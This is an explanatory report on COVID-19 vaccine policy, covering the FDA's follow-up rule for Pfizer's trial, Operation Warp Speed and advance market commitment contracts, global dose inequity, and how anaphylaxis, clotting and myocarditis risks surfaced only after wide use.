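Pfizer only just met the FDA's rule that median follow-up be at least two months. It had started with about 30,000 volunteers and added some 14,000 after a gap, which pulled the median down. By 14 November, only 43.9 percent of all vaccinated volunteers had two months of follow-up, compared with 50.6 percent of those who had enrolled by 9 October. The FDA accepted the smaller group, which had 37,586 people, more than the trial's original target. This was a sensible reading of the rule, since a stricter one would have penalized Pfizer for enrolling more people.

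The placebo group had fewer than five severe cases in the main analysis, but when cases were counted from the first dose, there were nine in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group.

### The missing 32-case look

Pfizer's original plan included an even earlier look, at 32 cases. On 9 November, the day it announced its first results, the company disclosed that it had dropped this look after discussions with the FDA. A Pfizer executive told the news site STAT that the companies decided this in late October and paused laboratory testing of volunteers' samples while they settled the change. When testing resumed in early November, the trial already had 94 cases.

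If Pfizer had kept the interim analysis at 32 cases, the vaccine would almost certainly have passed. It could have passed with up to 6 of those cases in the vaccine group, and a vaccine with 95 percent efficacy would be expected to have one or two. Two cases in the vaccine group and 30 in the placebo group would give an efficacy estimate of 93 percent with a lower bound of about 74 percent, far above the FDA's 30 percent minimum.

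At the rate in the final data, an interim analysis at 32 cases would have included only about one severe case. A moderately good vaccine would probably have missed the efficacy threshold, and critics would have asked whether politics had influenced a decision based on so few people. Dropping this analysis also made the trial slightly stricter, because it removed one chance of a false success.

The pause in testing is harder to defend. It kept everyone from knowing the results while they changed the plan, which protected the trial from suspicion that they had looked at the results first. But the companies and the FDA could have settled the plan in the summer. Early results would have been useful even without an immediate application for authorization, since hospitals, states and the other vaccine companies were all making plans that depended on them.

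### Did the wait cost lives?

The case against waiting starts with the death rate. The FDA reported more than 260,000 American deaths from COVID-19 by 30 November 2020, and GAO reported 449,020 by 5 February 2021. Between those dates, about 2,800 people died each day, or nearly 40,000 every two weeks. By early November Pfizer had very strong evidence that its vaccine prevented disease, and each further day of follow-up delayed its use.

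It is less clear how much delay the follow-up rule caused. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, reached the two-month median on the 14th and applied on the 20th. Without the rule, it might have applied a week or so earlier. If it had also kept the interim analysis at 32 cases, it might have gained three or four weeks, but only if the rest of its application had been ready. The FDA wanted detailed manufacturing information at least a month before a company applied, regardless of how long researchers had followed the volunteers.

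An earlier authorization would also have released few doses. The Day's *FDA review confirms safety, efficacy of Pfizer coronavirus vaccine* (2020) reports that the White House task force expected no substantial fall in deaths until late spring, when 100 million high-risk people would be fully immunized. That forecast concerns national totals, though, and a small number of doses can save many lives if they go to the right people.

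Nursing-home residents accounted for roughly a third of American COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Protecting all of them two weeks sooner with a 90 percent effective vaccine would have prevented about 12,000 deaths at the winter rate. Reaching every home took weeks, however, so a few thousand lives is a more plausible estimate. The number could be higher if starting sooner had also meant fixing the early distribution problems sooner.

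The case for waiting rests on trust as well as safety. Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the follow-up short "could destroy the scientific credibility" of an authorization. Drug companies had reason to agree, since they gain little from a vaccine that people refuse, and Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) reports that the industry supported the standards. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that some outside experts at the advisers' meeting on 22 October doubted that two months was long enough, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data in a draft of its own rules.

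It is hard to measure how much trust the FDA's rule protected. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September, then recovered to 60 percent in late November. But by then the companies had announced excellent results, which alone could explain the recovery.

But even a small effect on trust would matter. One percentage point of American adults is about 2.6 million people. More than 400,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021, so if that many people went unvaccinated and faced the average adult's risk, around 4,000 of them would die. Losing one or two points of uptake could therefore have cancelled the benefit of authorizing the vaccine two weeks sooner. An authorization just before the election, against the advice of the FDA's own scientists, could easily have lowered uptake by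 more than that.

*Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) also reported reassuring later data, with 91 percent efficacy over six months and a gradual decline. The second month of follow-up revealed nothing that would have changed the decision, but the FDA could not have known that in October, and its rule was reasonable given what it did know.

A narrower authorization might have saved some of the lives lost to the delay. The FDA had said it would weigh each request according to the people who would receive the vaccine, and a nursing-home resident in November 2020 had far more to gain from an early dose than a healthy 30-year-old. But many nursing-home residents die of other causes in any month, so some would have died soon after vaccination. With only a few weeks of safety data, the FDA would have struggled to show that the vaccine was not to blame.

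## Guaranteed purchases and advance market commitments

A company that invests in a vaccine before the trial results takes the risk that the vaccine will fail. Even if the vaccine works, the company may find no buyer, or the buyer may wait until the factory is built and then insist on a low price.

When OWS paid for trials and factories, it took over much of the risk of failure. Economists call this push funding because the funder pays before anyone knows the result, as with a research grant. Pull funding, such as a prize, is a promise to pay for a result, and the funder owes nothing if no one achieves it.

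A grant lets a small firm start work it could not otherwise afford, but the funder has to choose whom to back. With pull funding, companies decide for themselves whether to go ahead, and they have little reason to spend on a vaccine they don't believe in. But they have to raise the money themselves and bear the loss if they are wrong, so a promise of later payment is worth more to a company like Pfizer than to a start-up.

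### The fear of a low price

Suppose a dose is worth $2.60 to the buyer. Making it costs $1 and its share of the factory costs another $1, so producing it would create 60 cents of value. Once the factory exists, however, the company can't recover what it spent on it, and the two sides bargain only over the $1.60 between the value of the dose and the cost of making it. If they split this equally, the company gets 80 cents towards the $1 per dose it spent on the factory, so a company that expects this outcome won't build the factory.

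Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, show that without a prior commitment a company builds capacity only for doses worth at least

c + κ ÷ β

where c is the cost of making a dose, κ is its share of the factory and β is the fraction of the bargaining gains that the company can keep. Everyone together would be better off if it built for every dose worth more than c + κ. In the example the company's cut-off is $3 when it should be $2, so people whose doses are worth something in between go without. The problem is worst when β is small, as it may be when a few aid agencies buy on behalf of many poor countries.

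### How an advance market commitment works

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the advance market commitment (AMC) as a remedy in 2004. Donors set aside a fund and publish a specification for a vaccine. Any company whose vaccine meets the specification can collect a subsidy on each dose it sells to poor countries until the fund runs out. In return, the company agrees to keep its price low afterwards.

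Suppose an advance market commitment fund holds $1.5 billion and only one company can make the vaccine. The company eventually collects the whole fund if it can make 30 million doses a year, and collects it sooner if it can make 60 million. If the unspent money earns interest, both payouts are worth the same to the company, so the fund gives it no reason to build the larger plant. Kremer and colleagues prove this for a single supplier, which means donors could spend $1.5 billion without getting any extra capacity.

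They can fix this by making each company's share of the fund depend on how much it promises to supply. If the target is 200 million doses a year, a company that promises 30 million earns $225 million, and one that promises 60 million earns $450 million. A forcing contract goes further by setting the quantity and paying only if the company delivers it.

The simple fund can still help with a vaccine that nobody has invented yet, because a company's decision to do the research depends on how much it can collect in total. But donors have to write the specification years before they see the product, and a company might meet it with a useless vaccine. The donors might even agree to buy it, since the purchase would release the locked-up money for them and the company to share. Kremer and colleagues therefore want the receiving country to pay a little towards each dose, because it would refuse to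 pay anything for a useless vaccine.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Donors first tried an AMC for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year. In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

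Under the terms described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), the vaccine had to suit developing countries and cover the strains common there. Companies competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, and their shares of the fund followed the 200-million-dose rule described above. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and more in later rounds.

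Supply to the 73 eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the final evaluation of the scheme. By 2018 nearly half the young children in those countries had received all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, though some of those children would have received it without an AMC.

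#### Invention or supply?

There is little sign that the AMC sped up invention. The donors chose pneumococcus in 2006, when two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development, and both arrived about when their makers had expected. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) concludes that the scheme had "very little influence" on research and development. The donors hoped to attract a third manufacturer, but the Serum Institute of India reached the market five years later than planned, despite also receiving grants from the Gates Foundation. The AMC did encourage GSK and Pfizer to develop four-dose vials, which are easier to store and cheaper per dose.

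This was a weak test of whether pull funding can produce new vaccines. The target vaccine was nearly finished when the funding became available, and the eligible countries made up only about a tenth of the world market by value, so most of the reward for inventing a better vaccine came from other countries.

The evidence on supply is better. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If its coverage had grown as slowly as that of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunized, and 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

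One comparison vaccine isn't enough to settle the question, and the three economists had helped design the AMC. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of published reviews of their paper, suggests testing how robust the estimates are. GSK and Pfizer had also planned part of their roughly $500 million investment before the AMC began. Gavi had spent $1.18 billion on the vaccine by March 2015, compared with $851 million from the AMC fund.

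Still, the AMC could have been worthwhile even if it caused only part of the difference. If it caused all of it, its $1.5 billion bought years of healthy life for about $125 each, excluding what Gavi and the countries paid. If it caused a tenth, the figure is $1,250, which is high for a very poor country but not outrageous.

The scheme could probably have supplied more children if its designers had pursued fewer goals. They reserved part of the fund for a third manufacturer, so GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have. Supply was short for the first three or four years, and some countries had to delay their programmes while the third manufacturer was still years away.

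### The contracts that OWS signed

Before vaccines were authorized, OWS also promised to buy them, but its contracts were mostly advance purchase agreements, which are orders from one named company. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) calls them "AMC-like". OWS picked its suppliers, negotiated separately with each and set no common price ceiling. A seventh company whose vaccine met the FDA's threshold could not have claimed the same terms.

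The table gives the totals as of 1 March 2021 from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

| Company | Doses ordered | Purchase contracts | Separate development money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 300 million | $5.97 billion | None |
| Moderna | 300 million | $4.94 billion | $954 million |
| AstraZeneca | 300 million | $1.2 billion | None listed |
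| Johnson & Johnson | 100 million | $1 billion | $456 million |
| Novavax | 100 million | $1.6 billion | None listed |
| Sanofi-GSK | 100 million | $2.04 billion | $31 million |

The last two columns overlap. For example, HHS described the $2 billion for Sanofi-GSK as paying for both clinical trials and large-scale manufacturing.

Pfizer's contract is the purest example of pull funding in the table. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, on delivery and only after FDA authorization, with an option to buy 500 million more. If the vaccine had failed, Pfizer would have received nothing. Nagar and colleagues suggest that the purchase orders gave companies certainty even if their vaccines failed, which may be true of some of the other contracts but isn't true of Pfizer's. Kremer and colleagues say Pfizer's contract resembles a forcing contract, the type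 their theory favours for getting capacity built.

Moderna received both kinds of support. It was due up to $955 million for development, and in August 2020 it won an order worth up to $1.525 billion for its first 100 million doses, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Moderna Announces COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Agreement with U.S. Government*. The order included bonuses for on-time delivery. If the vaccine had failed in phase 3, the public would have lost the money already spent on development.

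Paying on delivery limited the government's financial risk but did less to protect the schedule. OWS was counting on Pfizer for more than two-thirds of the doses it expected in late 2020, but the contract required little reporting about delays. An NPR investigation carried by WGCU News (2021) found that officials didn't know how many doses would arrive and that Pfizer's estimates kept dropping. A government has less leverage to demand information about production when it only orders the product than when it finances the factory.

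### Paying companies only if they fail

In *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines*, Manheim and Foster (2021) propose a different way to share the risk. They reason that a company with a successful vaccine will make money by selling it, so the government needs to help only if the vaccine fails.

Their model is the put option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to sell something at an agreed price. In their example, a company could produce 100 million doses within six months but won't invest until its phase 3 results arrive in a year. The government offers to take over the plant and equipment for 90 percent of what they cost, up to a limit set at the start. This lets the company build during the trial. The company sells the doses if the vaccine works. If the vaccine fails, the company hands over the plant after an audit and bears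 a tenth of the loss.

In the earlier example, a company building early spends $1 billion on a factory for a vaccine with a 30 percent chance of success. Without help, it needs a successful vaccine to earn at least $3.3 billion after production costs to break even on average. With the guarantee, the company loses only $100 million if the vaccine fails, so it needs to earn only $1.23 billion if the vaccine works. The government pays $900 million if the vaccine fails and nothing if it works, so its expected cost is $630 million, less whatever it can get for the factory. A grant for the whole factory would cost $1 billion whether or not the vaccine worked.

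Leaving the company with a tenth of the loss discourages it from building for vaccines it expects to fail. Manheim and Foster suggest two ways to strengthen this incentive. The government could charge a small fee for the option, or reduce the payout each month, for example by one percentage point from a starting level of 95 percent, so that a company with bad news has a reason to stop quickly. They also think officials could sign these deals faster than purchase contracts, because nobody has to agree on a vaccine price in advance.

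The idea is clever, but they knew of nobody who had tried it. The guarantee covers the risk of failure but doesn't promise a buyer or a price, so a company worried about hold-up would still want an order. A small firm would have to borrow the construction money against the guarantee. A company that bears only a tenth of the loss also has less reason to run its plant carefully. The government would therefore need to decide whether to pay out when the vaccine works but the factory ruins it, as happened at Emergent. It would also need a rule for vaccines that work but arrive too late to sell.

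### How much did OWS speed up the vaccines?

It is hard to credit OWS with the first vaccine, Pfizer's. When the July order was announced, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company had already begun clinical work and large-scale manufacturing "at our own risk", according to BioNTech (2020). He had reason to make Pfizer look bold, but the large-scale phase of the trial began five days after the announcement, much too soon for the order to have prompted it.

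Pfizer also did not need an American contract to know that people would want the vaccine, because it was in advanced talks with several other governments. The German government gave BioNTech €375 million in September 2020, so the vaccine did receive public development money, though not from OWS.

The July order may still have helped a little. It fixed a price before the trial results, which removed the risk of hold-up on the first 100 million doses, and it made further spending on capacity easier to justify. Pfizer may also have invested in the spring partly because it expected governments to place such orders. But the contract seems unlikely to have brought forward the December authorization by more than a few weeks, and the effect may have been close to zero.

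OWS probably made more difference to Moderna, a newcomer that could not easily have paid for a large trial and a manufacturing network by itself. Some of the credit belongs to BARDA, which was backing Moderna before OWS existed. Moderna was due to supply about 20 million doses by the end of December and 100 million by the end of March. If it had run three months late without the programme's money and trial sites, the country would have been about 80 million doses short at the end of March, enough to vaccinate 40 million people. The three months are a guess, but a delay of that size seems likely for a company in Moderna's position.

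OWS probably made many more doses available in the months after the first authorization, but did little to bring that authorization forward. Nagar and colleagues are also cautious about crediting the purchase contracts, partly because demand was already very high.

Even a small speed-up would have justified the cost. The government had committed at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). *Preparing for a Pandemic* estimates that speeding up national vaccination was worth $130 billion a month, so the programme would have paid for itself by speeding it up by about five days. In practice, an even smaller gain would have been enough, because the country would have had to buy vaccines anyway.

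### Objections to guaranteed purchases

#### Did governments pay too much?

Activists complained that $3.50 a dose for the pneumococcal vaccine was more than it cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price also has to be high enough for companies to build capacity, and that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much. On their assumptions, $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk of driving the companies away. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, accepts that the AMC increased supply but says it failed to meet all its objectives.

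The argument for paying generously is stronger for COVID-19. If OWS had bargained $5 off each of Pfizer's 300 million doses, it would have saved $1.5 billion. Each month of delay cost the United States $130 billion, so eight hours of delay would have cost about as much as the discount saved. But this justifies a high price only if a lower one would have slowed Pfizer down, and nobody outside the company knows what price it would have accepted.

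#### What did the public get back?

Taxpayers financed the development of Moderna's vaccine and then bought the doses, but the contracts suggest they got a discount in return. The government paid Moderna $1.03 billion less than it paid Pfizer for the same number of doses, slightly more than the $954 million it had put into development. The similarity between the two amounts may be partly a coincidence. The discount also depended on the vaccine working, and it did not repay earlier public research or give taxpayers a share of Moderna's sales abroad.

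A government could ask for more, such as a cap on the company's profit margin. Manheim and Foster think such conditions are reasonable but warn that they can weaken the incentive to invest or delay the deal. In 2020, a week of extra negotiation could easily have cost more than a lower price would have saved.

#### Did rich countries buy their way to the front?

The most serious objection to advance purchase agreements is that they left fewer doses for other countries. A company must honour these agreements before it supplies anyone else. The July 2020 deal with Pfizer and BioNTech let the United States claim up to 600 million doses, nearly half of the 1.3 billion that the companies then hoped to make by the end of 2021. By April 2021 the US government had bought 1.2 billion doses from all its suppliers, more than three for every American. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that by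 the end of 2021, 75 percent of people in wealthy countries had received two doses, while in some of the poorest countries fewer than 2 percent had received one. The 104 countries that limited exports of vaccines or the materials to make them made this gap worse.

Gavi tried to prevent this through COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme. Its advance market commitment (AMC) fund was supposed to give poorer countries access at the same time as wealthier ones, according to 3ie's *Study of the COVAX Facility and Advance Market Commitment*. The vaccination figures show how far it fell short of that goal.

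Early orders that led companies to expand production helped pay for factories that later supplied everyone, as defenders of these orders argue, but an order for doses a company would have made anyway only changes who gets them first. Pfizer's first American order probably did more to change who got doses first than to increase supply, since the company had already begun large-scale manufacturing. A rich country that wants to protect its own people without delaying doses for others should pay for additional capacity and release its remaining reserved doses as soon as it has enough.

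## Rare harms the trials could not detect

Because companies had made doses before the trial results and governments had ordered them in advance, millions of people received each vaccine within weeks of its authorization. Only about 15,000 to 22,000 had received it in its main trial. Three serious harms then appeared: a severe allergic reaction, blood clots with low platelets, and inflammation of the heart. Each is so rare that a trial of this size would probably contain no cases.

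### The rule of three

Suppose 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none of them develops a particular illness. The vaccine may still cause it. If each of n people has a chance p of falling ill, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that fits the trial reasonably well is the one at which everyone would escape only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

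p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a trial finds no cases of a harm among n people, the 95% upper bound on the harm's rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 20,000 people the bound is about 1 in 6,700, so the trial can't rule out a harm that affects 150 of every million people vaccinated. The same limit applies to any test that finds no failures, including a safety test of an AI model.

One or two cases of clots or heart inflammation in a trial rarely show whether the vaccine was responsible, because both conditions also occur in unvaccinated people.

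In *Cerebral venous thrombosis after COVID-19 vaccination*, Gürtler, Seitz and Schramm (2021) argue that regulators therefore have to watch closely for rare side effects once a vaccine is in use. In the United States, the first warnings usually come from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run together. According to Nair's *Summary of Reports of Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia Syndrome (TTS) in U.S.*, it received about 50,000 reports a year before 2021. Under an EUA, anyone giving the vaccine must report serious illnesses that follow it, whether or not the vaccine seems to have caused them. The system covers everyone vaccinated, but it misses cases that nobody reports and has no placebo group.

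### Anaphylaxis

Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can stop a person breathing, was the easiest of the three harms to trace to the vaccines because it usually starts within minutes. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Anaphylaxis* mentions two early cases in Britain, which began vaccinating six days before the United States.

American clinics gave 1,893,360 first doses of Pfizer's vaccine between 14 and 23 December 2020. *Allergic Reactions Including Anaphylaxis After Receipt of the First Dose of Pfizer-BioNTech* (2021) reports that officials reviewed 175 possible severe allergic reactions and confirmed 21 as anaphylaxis, or 11.1 per million doses. The usual rate for vaccines is 1.31 per million, according to *Allergic Reactions to Current Available COVID-19 Vaccinations*. None of the 21 patients died. Nineteen were women, although women had received just under two-thirds of the doses.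 For Moderna's vaccine, *Allergic Reactions Including Anaphylaxis After Receipt of the First Dose of Moderna* (2021) reports 10 cases in about 4 million first doses, or 2.5 per million.

Pfizer's trial did not detect the risk of anaphylaxis. At a rate of 11.1 cases per million, there was a nearly 80 percent chance of seeing no cases among its roughly 22,000 vaccinated participants. The trial also excluded people who had previously had a severe reaction to a vaccine.

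The true rate of severe allergic reactions is uncertain. Researchers followed 64,900 people through their first dose of a messenger RNA vaccine and counted 16 cases, or about 250 per million. Unreported cases must explain some of the gap between this rate and the lower rate based on reports. But at 250 per million, Pfizer's trial should have had about five cases, and no such cluster appeared. The researchers probably counted some milder reactions or followed a group with more allergies.

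The risk of anaphylaxis was easy to manage once doctors knew about it. Health officials told clinics to watch people for 15 minutes after the injection, or 30 minutes if they had a history of anaphylaxis. Of the 21 reactions to Pfizer's vaccine, 18 began within 30 minutes.

### Clots with low platelets

In rare cases, people who received the Johnson & Johnson or AstraZeneca vaccine developed clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain. At the same time, their counts of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, fell. According to *Covid-19 vaccines and thromboembolic complications*, the likely cause is an immune response to a blood protein, and this response activates platelets and uses them up.

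#### The case in the trial

Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, gave its vaccine to 21,895 people in its phase 3 trial. One of them, a healthy 25-year-old man, developed a fever and headache nine days after vaccination. On day 19 he had a seizure, and doctors found bleeding in his brain. Two days later they found a clot in one of the large veins that drain it. They removed the clot, but another had formed by day 23.

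The investigator first thought the vaccine had caused a man's illness, and Janssen paused the trial. Experts found no clear cause but suggested that an earlier infection and an unusual feature of his anatomy might have contributed. The investigator and the company finally judged the illness unrelated to the vaccine.

The FDA was more cautious in its February 2021 *Janssen Ad26.COV2.S (COVID-19) Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*. Its reviewers counted 15 clotting problems of all kinds among 14 people in the vaccine group, and 10 in the placebo group. Chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavourable to the vaccine about a quarter of the time. The FDA said it could not rule out that the vaccine had contributed, and recommended monitoring for clots after authorization.

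This was the better reading, because failing to find another cause is not a reason to rule out the vaccine. But one case among 21,895 people was too little to show how large the risk was, since it is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 870,000 to 1 in 3,900. The FDA's account of the man's illness does not mention his platelet count, although Nair later listed him as having had low platelets. Low platelets would have been the most useful clue, but in February nobody had yet described the syndrome in vaccinated people.

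#### The April pause

A pattern of rare blood clots became clear in Europe first. By early April 2021, about 34 million people there had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, and regulators had reports of 169 clots in the brain's veins and 53 in abdominal veins. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* points out that these numbers might not have exceeded the normal rate. The problem was noticeable because the clots occurred with low platelet counts, an unusual combination. Several countries suspended the vaccine, and some later stopped recommending it for women under 55 or 60.

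Americans began receiving Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 2 March. FDA doctors read incoming reports every day to find possible cases and requested the medical records. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* counts 13,725 reports about the vaccine in its first weeks, of which 97 percent were not serious and 17 were confirmed cases of the syndrome.

On 13 April, six weeks after the first injections, the FDA and CDC recommended a pause because of six cases, all in women aged 18 to 48. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agencies had confirmed 15 cases among 8 million doses by 21 April. Three of the women had died. Symptoms had started 6 to 15 days after vaccination.

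The CDC's outside advisers voted 10–4 on 23 April to resume using the vaccine in all adults, with a new warning. The members who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. Officials had estimated that, over the following month, a million doses given to women aged 50 and over would prevent 394 COVID-19 deaths and cause one case of the clotting syndrome. A million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent six deaths and cause seven cases. If a fifth of those seven women died, as in the first 15 cases, vaccination would still save a few lives on balance. But a younger woman who could get a messenger RNA vaccine had little reason to choose this one.

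By the end of August 2021, doctors had identified 54 cases and eight deaths among people who had received 14.1 million doses, according to *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022).

| Age | Women, cases per million doses | Men, cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 30–39 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| 40–49 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 50–64 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
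| 65 and over | 1.8 | 0 |

Seventeen of the 54 patients were men, although in April the syndrome had looked like a risk only for women. Surveillance also linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The trial had recorded one case each in the vaccine and placebo groups.

It is unclear how many lives the pause saved. The pause gave officials time to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common blood thinner. But 5 of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did 3 of the 15 vaccinated after it. Oliver and colleagues think severe brain clots progressed too quickly for the advice to help. Meanwhile, the share of adults willing to take this vaccine fell from 49 to 19 percent. Survey results conflicted on whether the pause also put people off other COVID-19 vaccines.

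By December 2021 the United States had plenty of messenger RNA vaccine, and the advisers voted 15–0 to recommend it over Johnson & Johnson's. The FDA restricted use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in May 2022, 14 months after the first injections.

### Myocarditis

Myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart muscle, took longest to link to a vaccine. The risk is highest in males aged 12 to 30 during the two weeks after their second dose of a messenger RNA vaccine, according to *Myocarditis associated with COVID-19 vaccination*. Most countries vaccinated older people first, so few young men received a second dose in the first months.

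Israel vaccinated quickly, and its health ministry actively looked for cases of myocarditis. *Rare Heterogeneous Adverse Events Associated with mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines* reports 136 definite or probable cases after the second dose among about 5.1 million people by the end of May 2021. Of these patients, 91 percent were male and 76 percent were under 30. In the United States, doctors and patients had reported 1,226 suspected cases by June, and the CDC had confirmed 323 of them, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis*.

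The table gives rates from *2023 Chinese expert consensus on the impact of COVID-19*, which collects the Israeli and early American figures.

| Country and vaccine | Group | Cases per million after second dose |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, Pfizer | Males 16–19 | 151 |
| Israel, Pfizer | Females 16–19 | 10 |
| US, Pfizer or Moderna | Males 12–17 | 63 |
| US, Pfizer or Moderna | Males 18–24 | 51 |
| US, Pfizer or Moderna | Females 12–29 | 4.2 |
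| US, Pfizer or Moderna | Males 30 and over | 2.4 |
| US, Pfizer or Moderna | Females 30 and over | 1.0 |

Israel's rates are probably higher partly because its officials searched for cases instead of waiting for reports. Moderna's vaccine carries more risk than Pfizer's. Among people under 30, there were 130 extra cases per million second doses of Moderna's vaccine and 26 of Pfizer's in French data, and 190 and 57 in Nordic data.

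The original trials missed this harm, and doctors identified it only after millions of vaccinations, as *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* explains. Even at the Israeli rate for teenage boys, a trial would have needed to vaccinate about 20,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of at least one case. Pfizer vaccinated about 1,130 children in its trial of 12- to 15-year-olds, and roughly half were boys. At the American rate, the trial had less than a 4 percent chance of including a case.

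In June 2021, six months after the first American injections, the CDC's advisers concluded that the vaccines' benefits still outweighed the risk of myocarditis. The FDA added myocarditis to both vaccines' labels that year. The advisers later estimated that a million vaccinated men aged 18 to 49 would have 13 cases of myocarditis and avoid 3,052 hospital stays for COVID-19 over six months. That age range is too wide to show whether the benefits outweighed the risk for the youngest men, who had most of the myocarditis cases and the lowest risk from COVID-19.

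#### The evidence in 2026

Most patients with myocarditis after vaccination recover, though some have lasting signs of damage. *Manufacturing a scandal*, a June 2026 CIDRAP opinion article by the physician Jake Scott, summarizes several studies. Among 333 young American patients, none died of heart problems or needed a transplant, but 60 percent of those who had a follow-up heart scan still had abnormalities that can indicate scarring. In France, 0.2 percent of patients with myocarditis after vaccination died within 18 months of leaving hospital, compared with 1.3 percent of those with myocarditis after COVID-19.

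The number of deaths is in dispute. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 American children. Scott argues that a 73-page review by the agency's safety scientists, dated a week later, does not support the memo. But Scott accepts that fatal myocarditis after vaccination is "rare but real". The review recommended that the labels mention fatal outcomes. By late October 2026 the FDA had not made the change, according to The Highland County Press' *COVID Coverup*, an opinion piece hostile to the agency.

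McCrear (2026), in *Unvaccinated COVID-19 Infection Tied to Higher Myocarditis Risk*, reports on a study of 4 million people. Unvaccinated children and young adults who caught COVID-19 had a higher risk of myocarditis and death than those who received Pfizer's vaccine and were never infected. This is evidence that infection endangers the heart more than the vaccine does. But the comparison doesn't quite match the choice families face, because a vaccinated teenager may still catch COVID-19 and an unvaccinated one may not.

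The FDA now approves the vaccines for fewer people. Pfizer's 2026–27 version is approved for everyone aged 65 and over and for people aged 5 to 64 with an underlying condition, according to ABC News' *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2026). Moderna's has the same limits, except that the minimum age is six months. The approvals therefore exclude healthy teenage boys and young men, who have the highest risk of myocarditis.

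### Would slower trials have been safer?

A trial can miss a harm because it has too few people, ends too soon or excludes those at risk. Running the trial longer fixes only the second problem. Anaphylaxis begins within minutes or hours, and the other two harms usually appear within about two weeks. The two-month median follow-up that the FDA required was therefore long enough for all three, but the trials had too few people to detect them.

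| Harm | Cases per million | Expected cases in 20,000 vaccinated people | Vaccinated people needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clots with low platelets, Johnson & Johnson | 3.8 | 0.08 | 790,000 |
| Anaphylaxis, Pfizer | 11.1 | 0.2 | 270,000 |
| Myocarditis, messenger RNA, males 12–29 | 40.6 | 0.8, if all were males 12–29 | 74,000 males 12–29 |

If Janssen had followed its volunteers for five years before applying, its trial would have been no more likely to contain a second case of the clotting syndrome. Even a much larger trial might have missed the syndrome. South Africa gave the vaccine to about 477,000 health workers in a study without a placebo group. At the American rate, a study of that size would have about two cases on average and a one in six chance of having none. *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers* reports one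 clot in the brain's veins, in a woman whose platelet count was normal, so she did not have the syndrome.

Slower trials would have helped detect harms that take many months to appear, if those harms were common enough. Companies could also have used the extra time to enrol people they had left out. Janssen's trial excluded anyone who was pregnant or planned to be within three months, and only eight volunteers became pregnant by late January 2021. The FDA had a reassuring study in rabbits but almost no human evidence on pregnancy. A longer trial would not have changed that unless Janssen had also changed its enrolment rules.

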